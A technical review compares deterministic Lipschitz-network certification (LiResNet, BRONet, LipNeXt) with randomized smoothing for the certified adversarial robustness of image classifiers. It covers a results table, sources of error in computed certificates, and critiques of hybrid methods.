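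The first came with LiResNet, which *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced to tighten the bound on L in deep networks. Deep networks usually consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which can be far too high. When g(x) = −0.5x, for example, the block halves every change in its input, but the bound is 1.5. Hu and colleagues made g a single convolution and placed the activations between blocks. Each block is then one linear operation, so a program can estimate its constant directly.

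LiResNet also used a new training loss. The earlier loss pushed away only the strongest rival class for each image. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the strongest rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images early in training, so one pass could undo what another had achieved. The new loss pushes all the rivals away at once. LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14.

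Nine months later, in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) added large orthogonal layers and trained on extra images from a better diffusion model. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 rose from 70.0% to 78.1%. They still saw a clear gap between their results and those of smoothing. Variants of smoothing held the best results on the public certification leaderboard in September 2023. They argued that nobody had shown the gap to be a fundamental limit of deterministic methods.

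### 2025 and 2026: larger Lipschitz networks

In 2025 Bo-Han Lai and colleagues introduced BRONet, which builds its orthogonal layers from reflections. It certified 37.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, or 40.7% with generated training images. Its loss puts less weight on images whose margin is already large enough, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others. Several training methods for smoothing tend to do the opposite.

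*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) then removed two obstacles to building larger networks. Earlier networks recomputed their orthogonal matrices from free parameters throughout training. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix at every training step by an approximate rotation close to the identity, computed with a short series, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. It also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on one channel, with the image's edges wrapped round, preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. So they shift some channels by one pixel and use orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

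Their largest network, with two billion parameters, certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14. A separate version trained for radius 1.0 certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. The reported 3% gain over earlier work at the smaller radius leaves out BRONet's result with generated images, which was only half a point lower. More importantly, increasing network size kept helping. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width gave no improvement.

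On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, trained with extra generated images, certified 81.7% at radius 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. CAT-RS, the strongest of the noise-training methods compared earlier, certified 68.1% at 0.25 and 58.8% at 0.5 without extra images. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so LipNeXt is ahead at 0.25 and CAT-RS at 0.42. A diffusion classifier has the best smoothing result at these radii, well above both.

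More generated data may not be enough to close that gap. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert, in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, ten more points would take four times the data.

### L-infinity: the deterministic methods' best ground

An L-infinity ball is a range for each pixel, so interval bound propagation can use it directly. Smoothing has to convert from an L2 radius, and the L2 radius needed to cover a given L-infinity ball grows with the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, the usual L-infinity test radii of 2/255 and 8/255 require L2 radii of 0.43 and 1.74.

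At 8/255, Shi and colleagues certified 35.0% of images in 2021 with improved interval training. De Palma and colleagues reached 35.4% in 2023 by combining interval bounds with adversarial training. SortNet, a 2022 network whose Lipschitz constant is defined for L-infinity changes, certified 40.4%. Judging by its L2 results, CAT-RS would certify between 19% and 27%.

At 2/255 the two approaches perform about equally well. De Palma and colleagues certified 63.2% deterministically, and Blum and colleagues had certified 62.6% by smoothing in 2020. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still credits converted L2 certificates with state-of-the-art L-infinity robustness, but the figures support this only at 2/255, if at all.

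Progress in this area is partly due to tuning. For their 2024 benchmark, CTBench, Mao and colleagues retrained models with the main methods under equal conditions and found that much of the newer methods' reported advantage disappeared once the older methods were well tuned.

### The results side by side

The field's main survey, *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* by Linyi Li, Xie and Bo Li, covers both approaches. It first appeared in 2020, and the final version came out in 2023, before most of the deterministic results above. The next table updates the comparison. Accuracies are percentages, and "certain" means a guarantee with no failure probability. The L-infinity entries for CAT-RS are ranges inferred from its L2 results.

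| Norm, dataset and radius | Method | Certified | Unaltered | Passes per input | Guarantee | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, CIFAR-10, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 73.2 | 85.0 | 1 | certain | none |
| L2, CIFAR-10, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 81.7 | 92.7 | 1 | certain | generated images |
| L2, CIFAR-10, 0.25 | Smoothing, CAT-RS | 68.1 | 76.3 | 100,100 | 99.9% | none |
| L2, CIFAR-10, 0.28 | LipNeXt | 68.6 | 92.7 | 1 | certain | generated images |
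| L2, ImageNet, 0.14 | Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 56.1 | not given | 2,000 | high probability | none |
| L2, ImageNet, 0.14 | LiResNet | 35.0 | 45.6 | 1 | certain | none |
| L2, ImageNet, 0.14 | BRONet | 40.7 | 52.3 | 1 | certain | generated images |
| L2, ImageNet, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 41.2 | 57.0 | 1 | certain | none |
| L2, ImageNet, 1.0 | Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 37 | 57 | 100,100 | 99.9% | none |
| L2, ImageNet, 1.0 | Smoothing, BEiT and denoiser | 54.3 | at most 82.8 | about 20,000 | 99.9% | pre-training images |
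| L2, ImageNet, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 22.4 | 41.0 | 1 | certain | none |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Smoothing, CAT-RS | 59 to 68 | 76.3 | 100,100 | 99.9% | none |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | De Palma and colleagues | 63.2 | 80.1 | varies (solver) | certain | none |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Smoothing, CAT-RS | 19 to 27 | at most 62.3 | 100,100 | 99.9% | none |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | De Palma and colleagues | 35.4 | 53.4 | varies (solver) | certain | none |
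| L-infinity, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 40.4 | 54.8 | 1 | certain | none |

Several of these comparisons are unfair. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues compared their 56.1% for smoothing at radius 0.14 with LiResNet's 35.0%, and noted that the architectures differ. Replacing LiResNet with LipNeXt cuts the gap from 21 points to 15.

The pass counts exaggerate the difference in computation. LipNeXt's largest network has about 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so their passes are not equivalent. Smoothing's passes are also independent of one another, so a user with enough processors can run them at the same time. The deterministic L-infinity results of De Palma and colleagues, by contrast, depend on a solver that may run for minutes on a single image.

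Extra data is harder to account for. BEiT's pre-training images inflate smoothing's results at radius 1.0. The generated CIFAR-10 images seem a fairer addition because the diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, although Hu, Leino and colleagues introduced some outside information by discarding the worst fifth of the images using a classifier pre-trained on 940 million images.

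Papers on each method also tend to test it where it does well. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at a radius of 0.14, while smoothing papers start at 0.25 or 0.5 and go up to 2.0 or more. Smoothing papers usually test on a small sample of ImageNet, whereas a Lipschitz network can certify all 50,000 test images.

### When to prefer which

The strongest argument for smoothing is that it works with any base classifier, including the large transformers that Lipschitz methods cannot yet handle. At L2 radius 1.0 on ImageNet, even the smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 certifies more images than LipNeXt, and the best smoothing result, 67.0%, is three times LipNeXt's. With different noise, smoothing can also certify against deleted pixels, rotations or edits to program files.

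A Lipschitz network suits a system that has to check every input as it arrives, because it needs no random numbers and gives the same certificate each time. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson call smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, arguing that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high and that lowering it would take far more samples. The claim about extra samples is weak, since a much stricter confidence level barely reduces the radius that the same number of samples can certify. A more serious objection is that smoothing needs many samples to produce any useful certificate.

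Mangal and colleagues argue that Lipschitz training is the most promising route in the long run. In theory, if inputs of different classes lie far enough apart, a classifier can be accurate, robust and easy to certify. The theory does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth fit to the data may need d times as many parameters as a rough one, where d is the number of input entries. For CIFAR-10, d is about 3,000, which may be why LipNeXt improved so much when it was made larger.

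### Deterministic certificates can be false too

The theorem behind a deterministic certificate has no failure probability, but the program that computes the certificate may contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a formally verified certifier for Lipschitz networks, found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, the training method that LiResNet builds on. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a large share of them.

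A subtler problem is that programs can underestimate a layer's constant. The usual power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix, and its estimate approaches the true value from below. Suppose a matrix leaves one direction unchanged and shrinks another by 10%. If the vector starts halfway between the two, the first estimate is 0.95 instead of 1. With the same error in ten layers, the program would compute 0.61 times the true L and report radii about 1.6 times too large. More steps reduce the error, and a method called Gram iteration avoids underestimation by approaching the true value from above. Rounding can also affect the constant. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, so the reliability of its constant depends on how accurately that arithmetic keeps its matrices orthogonal.

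A smoothing user can lower α, the allowed probability of a false certificate due to sampling error, by drawing more samples. Programming errors are a risk in both smoothing and deterministic certification, and no setting lowers that risk.

### Hybrids

Some methods combine the two approaches. Derandomized smoothing counts every vote, so its certificate is deterministic. A Lipschitz bound on f can also enlarge the radius that a smoothed vote certifies.

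*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts random noise inside a network of Lipschitz layers. It reports higher certified accuracy than either approach alone, but its proof has a gap. It shows that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and concludes that a stack of blocks does too. The bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so ten blocks could have a constant of 1,024. The results appear to rely on this step, since some certify radii of 2.0 with σ = 0.25, while the largest radius the Gaussian formula can certify at that σ with 100,000 noisy copies is 0.95.

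Their baselines are also doubtful, because their ImageNet table lists the accuracies that Cohen and colleagues measured at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 as if they were for radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This makes smoothing look much weaker than it was.

A sounder combination would use the smoothed router from Dual Randomized Smoothing to choose between deterministic networks, such as one LipNeXt trained for radius 0.14 and another trained for 1.0. The certified radius would again be the smaller of the router's and the chosen network's. Only the router, which can be a small network, needs sampling, while the two-billion-parameter network runs once. The failure probability remains, because a false certificate for the router would invalidate the result.
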